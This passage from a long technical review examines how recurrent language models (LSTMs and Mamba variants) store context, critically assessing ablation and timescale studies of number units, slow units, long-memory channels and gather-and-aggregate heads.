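The less likely the failure would be if many units carried grammatical number, the more strongly it confirms that few do. Suppose the failure has a probability of 0.9 if few units carry number and 0.3 if many do. Observing it then triples the odds that few do. If the second probability is 0.7 instead, the odds rise by less than a third.

Some evidence suggests that the second probability is high. Lakretz and colleagues gave English versions of the nested sentences to four sizes of the transformer GPT-2. When the inner subject was next to its verb, the models made almost no errors on that verb. With three extra words between them, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four scored below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. Transformers have no memory cells to fill up, so a shortage of storage units doesn't obviously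 explain these errors. The sentences may be hard simply because they are rare in ordinary text. The weakness also isn't permanent, since Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, found that large language models outperformed people on nested sentences when a simple prompt came first.

It also doesn't follow that a network with few such units can track only one subject. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained an LSTM on an artificial language in which nested subjects were common. Removing one unit, number 23, brought accuracy close to or below chance on the middle and outer verbs of triply nested sentences when those verbs had singular subjects. Recordings showed that this unit encoded the grammatical number of all three subjects at once, with earlier subjects changing its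 value less. Such a code is sensitive to noise. In doubly nested sentences with twelve words instead of two between successive nouns and verbs, the unit no longer encoded the first subject's number. Still, the study shows that what a few units can store depends on what the network had to learn.

Ablation could test the explanation directly by silencing the top two number units while the network reads a sentence such as "the boy who the daughters near the women love knows the farmer". If the stored number of "boy" causes the errors on "love", accuracy on "love" should rise. The singular default couldn't produce that improvement, because it favours the incorrect "loves".

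## Finding slow units by swapping the earlier context

Lakretz and colleagues silenced units and tested agreement, so they would have missed units that held only other information, such as a sentence's topic or whether it was a question. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, searched for slow units without first choosing a task. They used the same English network, with two layers of 650 units, and measured how long earlier words kept affecting each second-layer unit. They then silenced two small groups of units. Silencing the slowest units harmed the network's predictions less than silencing random units did, except at the ends of sentences.

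### The same words after a different beginning

The idea comes from research on the human brain. *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex* (Chien and Honey, 2020) compared two groups of people who heard the same sentence of a story after different contexts. The groups' brain responses differed at first and then gradually aligned, more slowly in higher-order regions than in sensory ones.

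To test the network, the researchers took long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and split each one at a comma followed by "and". In their example, "The girl kicked the ball, and the boy caught it", the network would process "the boy caught it" once after its original beginning and once after a beginning from elsewhere in the novel. Both runs have the same words from "the boy" onwards, so any difference in a unit's stored value after that point must come from the earlier text. This difference disappears within a word or two in fast units but lasts longer in slow ones.

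They used 77 sentences, each with more than ten words before the split and more than 25 after it, and 30 replacement beginnings. Because the network had learned from Wikipedia, they kept only sentences that it predicted reasonably well. To smooth out noise, they fitted a logistic curve to each unit's difference $Y$ at word $x$ after the split:

$$Y(x) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}} + d$$

$L$ is the height of the fall, $x_0$ its midpoint, $k$ its steepness (negative for a falling curve) and $d$ the difference that remains. The unit's timescale is the number of words until the curve has fallen by half, rounded up. If the difference starts at 0.6 and ends at zero, the timescale is the number of words it takes to reach 0.3.

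The printed formula sets the target level at $(Y(0) - Y(24))/2$, half of the total fall, which is the halfway point only if the difference has fallen to zero by the last word. Suppose it falls from 0.6 to 0.12. The halfway point is 0.36, but the formula gives 0.24, which the curve reaches later. If more than a third of the initial difference remains at the end, the curve doesn't reach the target within the measured words. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, it overestimates the timescales of the slowest units, though this should matter less for the division into slow and fast.

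This timescale reflects information that the units preserve by passing it among themselves, unlike one calculated from forget gates. It also excludes units that are slow only because they never respond to the input, since they show no difference. Chien and colleagues dropped 14 units that showed no difference before the split or a growing difference after it, and one more that the curve didn't fit, which left 635. Some of the units with a growing difference may have been interesting, because a unit that reacts late to information stored elsewhere would show one.

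The measure ignores the size of the difference, so the slowest units are not necessarily the ones most affected by the earlier text. A unit whose difference shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 over eight words counts as slower than one whose difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 over five.

### Most units forget within three words

About 70 percent of the units had timescales under 3 words, and about 13 percent had timescales over 7. Some of the slowest units still differed considerably between the two contexts after more than 20 words, so their true timescales may be longer than the experiment could measure.

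These figures agree well with those from the forget gates of Mahto and colleagues' language model, where fewer than 10 percent of units had timescales above 10 steps. Mahto and colleagues defined timescale as the time taken to decay to 37 percent, which is about 10 words for a difference that decays exponentially and halves in 7. Both studies found a small minority of slow units, though they used different networks, texts and measurements.

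The timescales measured on 500 Wikipedia sentences correlated at 0.82 with those from the novel. Splitting sentences after the fifteenth word instead of at the conjunction gave timescales that correlated at 0.83 with the original ones, although several units became faster or slower. The fifteen-word split also controls for units that merely count words. With the conjunction split, a replacement beginning may be longer or shorter than the original, so such a unit would differ between the two runs. When both beginnings have fifteen words, counting can't produce a difference.

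However, most units kept almost no information across a full stop, and their timescales fell to nearly zero. The researchers tested this by replacing the first sentence in each of 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel.

The training text may be partly responsible. The Wikipedia test set that came with this network consists of unrelated sentences. If the training text was shuffled in the same way, remembering the previous sentence would not have helped the network predict the next word. Shuffling can't fully explain such effects, though, because large language models learn from continuous text and are also affected by sentence boundaries. Liu and Ding, in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, found that boundaries strongly affect how much earlier text both people and models use to predict a word. Skrill and Norman-Haignere,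 in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, report that the span of text affecting a model's internal values depends on distance in early layers and on structure in later ones. Still, the slow units in this LSTM mostly retain information only within a sentence.

### How much context the whole network uses

An LSTM language model can use much more than one sentence of context. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much by changing the text rather than the units. They trained LSTMs on the Penn Treebank and on Wikipedia articles, then gave them only the most recent words before the one to be predicted, to find the point where restoring older words made little difference. With 150 words on the Penn Treebank and 250 on Wikipedia, perplexity was within about 1 percent of its value with unlimited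 context. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.) Changing the network's size or training settings didn't alter this pattern.

The average hides large differences between words. Removing everything before the last 50 words did not worsen predictions of frequent words, and for words such as "the", only the last ten mattered. Predictions of rare words depended on more than 200 words of context.

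Khandelwal and colleagues also shuffled words instead of removing them. Shuffling a stretch of 20 words made the predictions considerably worse only if those were the most recent 20. Shuffling or reversing all the context more than 50 words back had no effect on the predictions. Replacing those distant words with random text did have an effect, so the network still used some information about which words had occurred, probably as a rough indication of the topic.

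This experiment measures what information the network uses, but not where the network stores it. Context swapping locates units that still differ after a change of context, but it doesn't show whether the difference affects the output.

Chien and colleagues also tried shuffling the words of the original beginning instead of replacing it. They found similar timescales for most units with both methods, and concluded that the units respond largely to the presence of individual words and less to their arrangement. This doesn't follow, because a unit that recorded only which words had occurred would show no difference between the original and shuffled runs. Timescales also ignore the size of the difference, so similar timescales don't show that shuffling and replacement had equally large effects.

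Some units, almost all of them slow, had longer timescales after replacement than after shuffling. Chien and colleagues suggest that these units need coherent text to hold on to the context. But a unit that keeps a rough record of the topic would give the same result, since replacing the beginning changes the topic and shuffling mostly preserves it. This explanation fits better with what Khandelwal and colleagues found about distant words. Comparing the sizes of the differences would help decide between the two explanations, because a topic unit should differ much less after shuffling than after replacement.

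### The critical number units were not especially slow

Lakretz and colleagues found the two number units and the syntax unit in this same network, so their timescales can be compared with those of all the other units. The syntax unit, 1150, had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th of 650. The number units, 776 and 988, had timescales of only about 3 words, and the paper ranks both 129th. A researcher who silenced the 100 slowest units one by one would have missed both number units, the two whose loss reduces agreement to chance.

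Slowness is therefore a poor guide to importance here, partly because of where the researchers split the sentences. The words after "and" usually start a new clause with its own subject. In "the boy caught it", the second word is the new subject, where a number unit clears its cell and may store a new value. The difference caused by swapping the earlier context then disappears from the unit within about three words, no matter how long the unit could have held the old value. The timescale measures when the unit clears its value in this kind of sentence. Measuring how long a number unit can hold a value would require splitting sentences between a subject and its verb, and changing the subject's number in the replaced part.

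A unit with a measured timescale of 3 words can still be a memory unit that keeps its content until a particular event occurs. Ranking units by average duration favours those that decay slowly in all circumstances.

### Controllers and integrators

Chien and colleagues next asked whether slow units are connected differently from other units. They looked at each unit's 1,300 weights to the input and forget gates of the second layer, and counted a weight as strong if it was more than 5 standard deviations from that unit's average. They found 258 strong weights across all units, with the most in unit 1150. Slower units tended to have more strong weights. The correlation was 0.31, so timescale accounts for about a tenth of the variation in these counts.

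To find a tightly connected group of units, Chien and colleagues then took the 258 largest of the 845,000 weights in the two matrices and treated each as a link between two units. They extracted a k-core, the largest group in which every member has at least $k$ links to other members, which can be found by repeatedly deleting units with fewer than $k$ links until every remaining unit has enough. Nine units remained at $k = 5$, and none at higher values. They call these "controller" units, because their strong weights to the gates let them influence what other units keep and discard. Many had medium or long timescales, although timescale played no part in the selection.

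The researchers chose the ten "integrator" units using a map that places units with similar outgoing weights close together. The controllers lay around the edge, far from one another and from the other units. The integrators were among the slowest units and lay near the centre, meaning their weights to the gates resembled the network's average pattern. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for how central or how slow a unit had to be.

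Neither selection used the damage from silencing, so noise in an earlier ablation cannot explain either group's apparent importance. Connection strength is the larger concern, because units with the strongest weights to the gates will tend to disturb many others when silenced, whatever information they contain.

### Opposite results for all words and final words

The researchers silenced each group and measured the change in the probability the network gave the correct next word. For comparison, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen second-layer units. They expected the integrators to matter most late in a sentence, when there is more context to draw on, so they also measured the change for only the last word before each full stop.

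In the table, $d$ is the difference between the chosen and random units, divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means silencing the chosen units did more damage than silencing the random ones.

| Silenced units | Words tested | $d$ | $t$ | p-value | Damage compared with random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | all | −4.85 | −34.28 | below 0.001 | more |
| 9 controllers | final | 0.67 | 4.74 | below 0.001 | less |
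| 10 integrators | all | 2.50 | 17.67 | below 0.001 | less |
| 10 integrators | final | −0.34 | −2.41 | 0.017 | slightly more |

The main text describes the first and last rows as evidence that the two groups have different roles, and leaves the other two rows to the appendix. Those two are harder to explain by the proposed roles. If controllers manage the gates of the whole layer, silencing them should also harm final words, probably more than silencing random units does, so their proposed role doesn't predict the reversal. It could mean that controllers matter little at the ends of sentences, or that the random units happened to matter a lot there, but we can't tell which from $d$ alone.

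The integrators' small effect on all words is easier to understand, because most words depend mainly on recent context, so losing a few slow units may not change the average prediction much. These units probably also affect other units' gates less, if resembling the average pattern means having few strong weights. To separate slowness from wiring, the researchers could have silenced ten fast units from the centre of the same map. If that did as little damage overall as silencing the integrators, the integrators' place in the wiring would explain their small effect.

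Predicting final words is also only a rough test of long-range memory, because a final word can depend mostly on the words just before it, as "door" depends on "opened the" in "after a week in the mountains he opened the door". A more direct test would combine ablation with context swapping. Suppose the network gives a final word a probability of 0.20 after the real beginning of the sentence and 0.12 after a random one, so the real beginning adds 0.08. If silencing the integrators lowers the first probability to 0.14 and leaves the second at 0.12, they accounted for three quarters of that gain. If it lowers both by 0.06, the damage is unrelated to the earlier text.

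### A hundred samples of text

A $t$ of −34 looks overwhelming, but what did the researchers sample? They tested the network on 100 batches of Wikipedia text, each 1,000 words long. For two groups of $n$ measurements with the same standard deviation $s$ and a difference $D$ between their means, $d = D/s$ and

$$t = \frac{D}{s\sqrt{2/n}} = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With 100 batches for the chosen units and 100 for the random ones, $t$ should equal $d$ times $\sqrt{50}$, or 7.07. Multiplying the four values of $d$ by 7.07 gives −34.3, 4.7, 17.7 and −2.4, which match the reported $t$ values. Each batch of text is therefore one observation in the test.

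The paper says the baseline used "the same number of randomly-selected units", but not how many random sets the researchers drew. If they drew one set for each comparison and tested it on all 100 batches, the test shows only that nine particular controllers differ from nine other units, and one random set can't support a p-value below 0.5. If they drew a new set for every batch, the variation between batches includes the variation between sets, so the comparison with an average random set is sound.

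The uncertainty matters much more for the integrators than for the controllers. If there was only one random set, it was typical, and average damage varies as much between sets as between batches, then about 37 percent of random sets would harm final words at least as much as the integrators did. The integrators' effect was only 0.34 standard deviations above the random average. Under the same assumptions, almost no random set would do as much damage overall as the controllers. The evidence that the slowest units support long-range prediction is therefore the result most likely to change with another random draw.

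The size of $d$ also depends on the length of the batches. With 4,000 words per batch, random variation between batches would be about half as large, and the controllers' $d$ would be near −10 for the same damage to the network. So a $d$ of −4.85 doesn't show that the predictions became much worse. The text doesn't report the average loss of probability, which would be more useful.

For the same reason, the values for all words and for final words aren't on the same scale. Sentences in Khandelwal and colleagues' Wikipedia data average about 24 words, which would put about 42 final words in each batch. If individual words vary equally, an average over 42 words varies about five times as much as one over 1,000. The integrators' −0.34 on final words would then correspond to about −1.7 on the scale for all words. Their effect on final words may therefore be larger than it looks, but the rescaling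 doesn't make the effect more certain.

### Other networks

Chien and colleagues measured timescales in three further networks. One, an LSTM with three layers of 1,024 units, predicts text character by character. They also trained a GRU and a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer to predict words. The correlations below are between a unit's timescale and its number of strong weights to the gates.

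| Network | Few slow units | Correlation | Slow units in the centre of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 650 units per layer | yes | 0.31 | yes |
| Character LSTM, 1,024 units per layer | yes | 0.24 | no |
| GRU | yes | −0.10 | no |
| LSTM, 100 units per layer | yes | −0.05 | several |

A small minority of units were slow every time. An even larger share of units were fast in a GRU that hadn't finished training, and the paper attributes the difference to this. This suggests that slow units develop gradually as the network learns.

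The link between slowness and strong connections didn't appear in the GRU or the small LSTM. The GRU's tightly connected core contained both fast and slow units. Chien and colleagues caution that the GRU predicted text much less well than the main LSTM, and that the two networks' connections are hard to compare because their weights are distributed differently. The 100-unit LSTM allows a closer comparison because it has the same gates as the larger one. Its small size doesn't explain the missing link, because with about 100 units, a measured correlation of −0.05 is compatible with true values between roughly −0.25 and 0.15, but not with 0.31.

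The paper reports ablations only for the LSTM with 650 units, so the distinction between controllers and integrators depends on one trained network. The 100-unit LSTM would be a good one to test next because its slower units don't have more strong connections to the gates than its faster ones. If silencing the slower units still did unusual damage, strong connections would be a less likely cause.

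## Long-memory channels in Mamba language models

The English LSTM had 1,300 units, few enough for researchers to silence each one in turn. The counterparts of those units in Falcon Mamba 7B, a recurrent language model, are its roughly 520,000 channels, so researchers have to choose candidates and remove them in groups. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) chose the channels that lose the least content over a text. When they cleared those channels once, at the start of a list, the model became much worse at recalling the first item. Clearing the same number of random channels made little difference.

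### A decay rate that changes with every token

Mamba passes each token through a stack of layers. Every channel in a layer stores a short list of numbers, $h_t$, which it updates like this:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$
$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input and $y_t$ its output. $A$ contains a fixed negative constant for each stored number, so the factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. $B_t$ sets how the input enters the store, $C_t$ sets how the channel reads the store, and $D$ passes some of the input straight to the output.

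The model computes new values of $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from each token. $\Delta_t$ is always positive and controls both forgetting and writing. For a stored number with $A = -1$, a $\Delta_t$ of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old value and gives the new input very little weight. A $\Delta_t$ of 2 keeps 14 percent of the old value and gives the new input 200 times as much weight.

A channel therefore has no fixed timescale. If its $\Delta_t$ is 2 at names and 0.01 at all other words, the trace of a name loses only a quarter of its strength over 30 ordinary words. The next name then removes most of what is left.

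Unlike the LSTM, Mamba also has no weights between channels in its recurrent update. Each stored number affects only itself at the next step, so the channels of one layer can't preserve a value by passing it back and forth. A higher layer can still store what a lower layer has just read out.

Companies now combine such layers with the attention layers of transformers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes one example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), purely recurrent models still trail transformers at retrieving earlier text, and the newest design, Mamba-3, exists only as small research models.

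### Recalling one item from a list

Airlangga and colleagues gave the model 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." and then a prompt such as "Mike likes", which it had to complete with the right name. Each subject, relation and object was a single token, and no name occurred twice in a list. They tested every position with 50 lists.

Falcon Mamba 7B recalled the first and last items best and those in the middle worst. Human memory shows the same two effects, which psychologists call primacy and recency. Recency is easy to explain in Mamba because late items have decayed for fewer steps. Inserting random tokens before the final prompt lowered recall at every position, and most of all for recent items, as one would expect if the model kept those in fast channels.

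Primacy is harder to explain, because the first item has had the longest time to decay. Part of the reason may be that the first item enters an empty store. When Airlangga and colleagues started layer 31 with random values between 0 and 1 instead of zeros, recall of the middle items improved and the curve became flatter.

The dip in the middle was deeper when all statements used the same verb. The paper attributes this to faster forgetting, but in its artificial sequences, where one token recurred at regular intervals, frequent repetition lowered the average $\Delta_t$, which slows forgetting and weakens writing to the state. If a repeated verb has the same effect, the model may have stored the middle items only weakly to begin with.

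### The retention product

To find channels that could carry the first item to the end of the list, the researchers multiplied each stored number's decay factors from the second token to the last one before the prompt:

$$M_j = \prod_{t=2}^{T} e^{\Delta_t A_j} = e^{-|A_j| (\Delta_2 + \Delta_3 + \dots + \Delta_T)}$$

$M_j$ is the share of the first token's trace that survives in stored number $j$. A channel counted as long-term memory if $M_j$ was at least 0.7 for more than 70 percent of its stored numbers. In a channel with 16 stored numbers, at least 12 would need to reach that 0.7 threshold.

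This measure is more exact than a timescale calculated from an LSTM's average forget gate, because it uses the decay at every token of a real text and Mamba has no recurrent weights between channels that could add to what a channel retains. However, the published procedure takes the decay factors from a single input, and another text could give different values of $\Delta_t$ and therefore a somewhat different set of channels.

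The fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the list grows. Eight statements with their full stops make 32 tokens, so a surviving share of 0.7 requires an average timescale of about 87 tokens. With 128 statements it requires about 1,400. The researchers found that longer lists called for a lower threshold and took this as a sign that more channels are involved. The arithmetic alone would call for a lower threshold, even if the same channels were involved at every length.

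As with slow LSTM units, a channel can have a high retention product and still store almost nothing. This happens when $\Delta_t$ is always close to zero. Multiplying the retention product by the size of the first write, $\Delta_1 B_1 x_1$, would identify such channels.

The qualifying channels were concentrated in a few of Falcon Mamba 7B's 64 layers, especially layer 17. This suggests that layer 17 acquired a special role during training, though it doesn't show what that role is.

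### What clearing a channel erases

In the main experiment, the researchers intervened on the long-memory channels in the three layers that had the most of them. They set the decay factor, $e^{\Delta_t A}$, to zero at the time of the first statement and did not intervene afterwards. They describe this as stopping early information from entering the channels.

That description doesn't fit the update equation. The decay factor multiplies only the old content, $h_{t-1}$, while the current token enters through the other term. Setting the factor to zero therefore erases what came before the token and stores the token itself as usual. The paper doesn't specify which of the statement's tokens it means, and the choice matters:

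| Decay factor set to zero at | Erased from the channel | Written as usual |
|---|---|---|
| "Mike" (first token) | nothing, the store is still empty | Mike |
| "likes" | Mike | likes |
| "Sara" | Mike, likes | Sara |
| all three tokens | Mike, likes | Sara |
| the full stop after "Sara" | Mike, likes, Sara | the full stop |

Unless they cleared the channels at the full stop, the channels still held the answer, "Sara", but lost the direct trace of "Mike", which the model needs to identify "Sara" as the right name to produce. Some information about "Mike" may still have survived, because lower layers and a short filter that mixes neighbouring tokens can add it to the input at "Sara".

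Researchers have also used this kind of one-step clearing on the Sokoban-playing network. Zero is a safer replacement value here than in most ablations because every channel starts at zero, so a zero state is hardly unusual this early in the text.

Recall of the first item fell sharply after the targeted clearing but stayed largely intact after the random one. The paper shows this in plots without stating the accuracies. With 50 lists per position, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. If each condition used its own lists, a difference of less than about 20 points between two conditions could be due to chance. The effect of targeted clearing also appeared with 16 and 32 statements.

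Airlangga and colleagues stress that the intervention spares short-term memory. This is almost inevitable, because the intervention clears the channels before the later statements enter them. The model's good recall of the later statements rules out a general breakdown, but the same channels might hold these statements as well as the earlier ones.

### Did the random channels have anything to lose?

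The paper doesn't report whether the random channels came from the same three layers as the chosen ones, so depth may explain part of the difference.

A larger problem is that channels with short timescales lose most of the first item's trace on their own. A channel with a timescale of 10 tokens keeps about 5 percent of that trace after 30 tokens, so clearing it at the start barely changes its content at the end. If most random channels are like this, the control removes information that would have disappeared anyway, and it would do little harm in nearly any recurrent model.

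Clearing random channels has some value as a control, since a fast channel may pass the first item to a higher layer before forgetting it, and clearing the channel early enough could prevent that. The small effect of random clearing suggests that the model doesn't need a large share of its channels to pass the item on. But the comparison mainly confirms that old information travels through channels able to hold it, and can't show that the chosen channels are special among slow ones.

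For that, the random channels should also be slow. Researchers could draw them from channels that just miss the threshold, or from slow channels in layers outside the top three. If clearing those did equal damage, the first item would be stored across many slow channels, and layer 17 would simply contain more of them than other layers.

The effect was weaker in the smaller Mamba 1.4B, and the researchers had to clear more layers to make it strong. They attribute this to memory being spread more widely in the smaller model. They lowered both thresholds to 0.5 and used the top three layers, because these settings had caused the largest fall in their earlier trials. Choosing settings by the damage they do favours the targeted channels over the random ones, unless both get the same number of attempts. With 32 statements the effect was smaller, probably because the intact model had already lost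 much of the first item.

### Ranking channels by their effect on the answer

Bajaj and colleagues selected channels without using retention. Their prompts repeated one token several times, each time followed by different random tokens, and ended with that token. They averaged, over 5,000 prompts, the probability the model assigned to the tokens that had come right after the earlier occurrences. In a second task, each prompt contained five three-token episodes spaced 200 random tokens apart and ended with two tokens that identified one of the episodes.

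They scored each channel $c$ by attribution:

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|u_c \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial u_c}\right|\right]$$

Here $u_c$ is what the channel adds to the token's representation, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct token. The derivative measures how sensitive that probability is to small changes in $u_c$. Multiplying it by $u_c$ gives a linear estimate of how much the log-probability would drop if $u_c$ were zero.

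The researchers then zeroed the highest-scoring channels, which means they selected channels using an estimate of the same damage they later measured. A larger loss than with random channels shows that the estimate works. Because the score uses an absolute value, a channel whose removal would improve recall can score as high as one whose removal would harm it.

The table gives the percentage of the recall signal lost, with negative numbers for gains:

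| Model | Channels removed | First task: chosen | First task: random | Second task: chosen | Second task: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 1% | 67.8 | −91.7 | 16.4 | −69.7 |
| | 5% | 98.4 | 6.2 | 64.1 | 27.3 |
| | 10% | 94.2 | 58.3 | 82.3 | 62.1 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | 1% | −17.2 | 9.6 | −7.3 | 14.7 |
| | 5% | 68.2 | 43.2 | 65.2 | 44.0 |
| | 10% | 96.9 | 58.9 | 91.6 | 70.1 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 1% | 11.2 | 35.7 | – | – |
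| | 5% | 92.6 | 11.0 | – | – |
| | 10% | 90.4 | 38.5 | – | – |

When 1 percent of channels are ablated, the chosen channels matter more than the random ones only in the smallest model. At 5 percent and above, they matter more in every model and task. The gap is then 92 points in Mamba and 82 in Falcon3-Mamba on the first task, but only 25 in RecurrentGemma, a hybrid that also uses attention.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that a sparse set of channels supports this kind of copying, though the set is sparse only relative to the model's total. A Falcon-Mamba model of this size has 64 layers with thousands of channels each, so 5 percent is more than ten thousand channels. If only a few dozen channels supported copying, removing the top 1 percent should already have ruined recall, provided that the scores ranked them correctly.

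Zeroing $u_c$ at every token also can't separate storage from recall. Clearing the high-attribution channels once, halfway through the prompt, would test storage better.

Even the order effects differ between the two studies. Falcon3-Mamba favoured early tokens in the first task and was less reliable for episodes near the end of the prompt in the second. Falcon Mamba 7B, by contrast, had shown a strong recency effect with lists of names. The models are closely related, so the form of the prompt probably explains much of the difference. Channels that seem essential for one kind of list may therefore not be essential for another.

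### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found much smaller groups with a different search. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, they looked for the components that let a model answer multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. They used MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25 percent. To choose the right letter, a model needs knowledge, but it also has to look back to see which letter went with which answer.

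They removed layers from the end of each model until its MMLU score collapsed, restored the layer responsible, and found that the last two remaining layers were critical. In Falcon-Mamba 7B these were layers 35 and 36. They then silenced the components of those layers one at a time, which are attention heads in a transformer and single channels in the original Mamba. Llamba 8B uses the later Mamba-2 design, where a head is a group of channels with a common decay. A team including Bick and Gu trained Llamba 8B to imitate the transformer Llama-3.1-8B.

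According to Bick and colleagues, the critical components do two jobs. A gather head condenses each answer option into its last token. An aggregate head in a later layer collects those summaries and picks out the relevant one. The researchers kept one gather and one aggregate head in Llama, one and two in Llamba, and four channels of each kind in Falcon-Mamba. They disabled everything else in the two layers and left all earlier layers intact. The table shows the MMLU scores in percent:

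| Kept in the two critical layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba 8B | Falcon-Mamba 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| gather and aggregate | 66.3 | 58.9 | 52.3 |
| aggregate only | 24.4 | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| gather only | 25.6 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| neither | 25.6 | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed in Llama and Falcon-Mamba, so the damage was specific to finding the right letter. Keeping eight of 16,384 channels gave Falcon-Mamba 86 percent of its full score. The paper reports no comparison with eight random channels, but the bottom row partly makes up for this. With no channels kept, the model's score was no better than guessing, and it's hard to see how eight arbitrary channels could add 27 points.

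The Llama column is the strongest evidence for a coordinated mechanism, since neither head helps alone but together they add 41 points. In Falcon-Mamba, however, the aggregate channels alone add 10.9 points and the gather channels alone add 14.4, for a sum of 25.3, nearly the 27.3 points they add together. Each group must be able to work with something else in the model, perhaps weaker gatherers in the layers below. Llamba lies between the two, with separate gains that sum to 20.6 points and a combined gain of 29.1.

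The evidence for coordination in the recurrent models therefore comes more from another test. The researchers restricted the gather heads to tokens within one answer option and the aggregate heads to the options' last tokens. They report that accuracy didn't drop, though it should have if these heads had been doing a different job.

Pruning the later layers also makes the few remaining components look more indispensable than they are in a complete model. When Bick and colleagues left all layers in place and disabled the 30 heads most important for looking up values in a list, Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 38.7 percent, while that of Llamba, the recurrent model, fell only from 60.7 to 58.1. They infer that state-space models use many weaker heads with overlapping functions.

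Layers 35 and 36 are also far from layer 17, where Falcon Mamba's slow channels are concentrated. The findings are compatible, since one method is meant to find channels that hold old content and the other to find channels that organize and retrieve it. But "the memory channels of Falcon Mamba" could mean two entirely different groups. Nobody has yet cleared the slow channels of layer 17 in the middle of a multiple-choice question to test whether the later channels depend on them.

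In hybrid models, the components responsible for long-range memory may be entirely outside the recurrent layers. Zamba2 7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Disabling the aggregating function of nine attention heads reduced its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, even though every recurrent layer remained intact.

### Information the model never stored

A recurrent model can fail to recall something because it lost the information or because it never stored it properly. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured how much of a text a Mamba model's final state retains by training a second Mamba to reconstruct the text from that state. For a model with 130 million parameters, the overlap with the original was 98.6 percent for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 percent for 128 and 66.6 percent for 256. Numbers were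 lost most often. In news text, the reconstruction omitted about half of them, and it still omitted 23 percent with a model of 1.4 billion parameters.

To rule out the limited size of the state, the usual explanation for such losses, Yarden and colleagues put the question first. Their Mamba-2 models read a name, then a phonebook, and had to produce that person's ten-digit number. A model that recognized the right entry would need to store only those ten digits, yet accuracy fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on long phonebooks.

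The researchers recorded $\Delta_t$ at the ten digits in the version with the extra word and imposed those values in the version without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the version with the word. The reverse exchange lowered accuracy to the level of the version without it. Scaling $\Delta_t$ up by a constant factor at those digits could bring accuracy close to 100 percent, and scaling it down could bring accuracy close to zero. The model therefore had enough capacity to store the number but wrote it too weakly.

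The reason seems to be how early in the stack of layers the right entry can be recognized. Each layer calculates $\Delta_t$ from the token's representation at that depth. With the extra word, a simple classifier could tell from the representation that an entry was the right one within one or two layers. Without the word, this took nearly ten layers, and $\Delta_t$ reflected the difference only several layers after that. By then the token had already passed some of the layers where stronger writing would have helped most.

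This changes how to interpret a channel ablation. If silencing a channel in an early layer ruins recall of the phone number, the channel may have stored the digits, or it may have carried the queried name forward so that later layers could recognize the entry. Imposing the intact model's $\Delta_t$ values during the ablation would help to distinguish these two cases. If recall returned, the channel controlled writing.

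The intervention changes only ten tokens out of thousands, but in all 128 heads of all 56 layers, so it provides no evidence that a few heads hold the number. Scaling $\Delta_t$ only in the heads with the highest retention products would be a natural next step.

### Content that the model can lose without harm

Wang and Reid examined what the recurrent state contains. They estimated which words a given state makes the model more likely to produce later, using the average effect of small changes to that state. One prompt asked about the northern border of the U.S. state where the Space Needle is. In one layer of a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, "Seattle" ranked first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never mentions the city. During that stretch, "Seattle" temporarily disappeared from the residual stream, the running representation of the current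 token that all layers read and add to. After the model read a list of 80 words, an average of 6.7 earlier words from the list ranked among the top five in at least one layer.

By the criteria of the LSTM studies, this looks like long-range memory, but the model didn't need it to answer correctly. When the researchers removed up to ten of the readable directions from the state at every token, in each of the 33 middle layers, all 37 previously correct answers remained correct. With only 37 answers, a true loss of up to 9 percent is still possible, but that would be far smaller than the collapse that followed the removal of two LSTM units.

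When the model had to name a member of a category, pushing the state along these directions brought a chosen alternative into its top five predictions in 258 of 335 cases, while random directions never did. Changing a component can thus steer the output even if the model can do without that component. Other parts of the state may hold the same information, or the answer may already have moved into the residual stream, which the state ablation didn't alter.

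The same study found a single component that is critical to the model but probably has little to do with memory. One of the 2,560 dimensions of the Mamba-2 model's residual stream is typically 128 times as large as the median dimension. Removing it from the middle layers took away 85 percent of the representation's squared length on average, and none of the 37 answers survived. In a Mamba-1 model of similar size, where the largest dimension accounts for only about 20 percent of the squared length, 22 of 27 answers survived its removal. A search that ranked components only by the damage from removing them would rank Mamba-2's oversized dimension first.

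## Clearing the memory of a network that plays Sokoban

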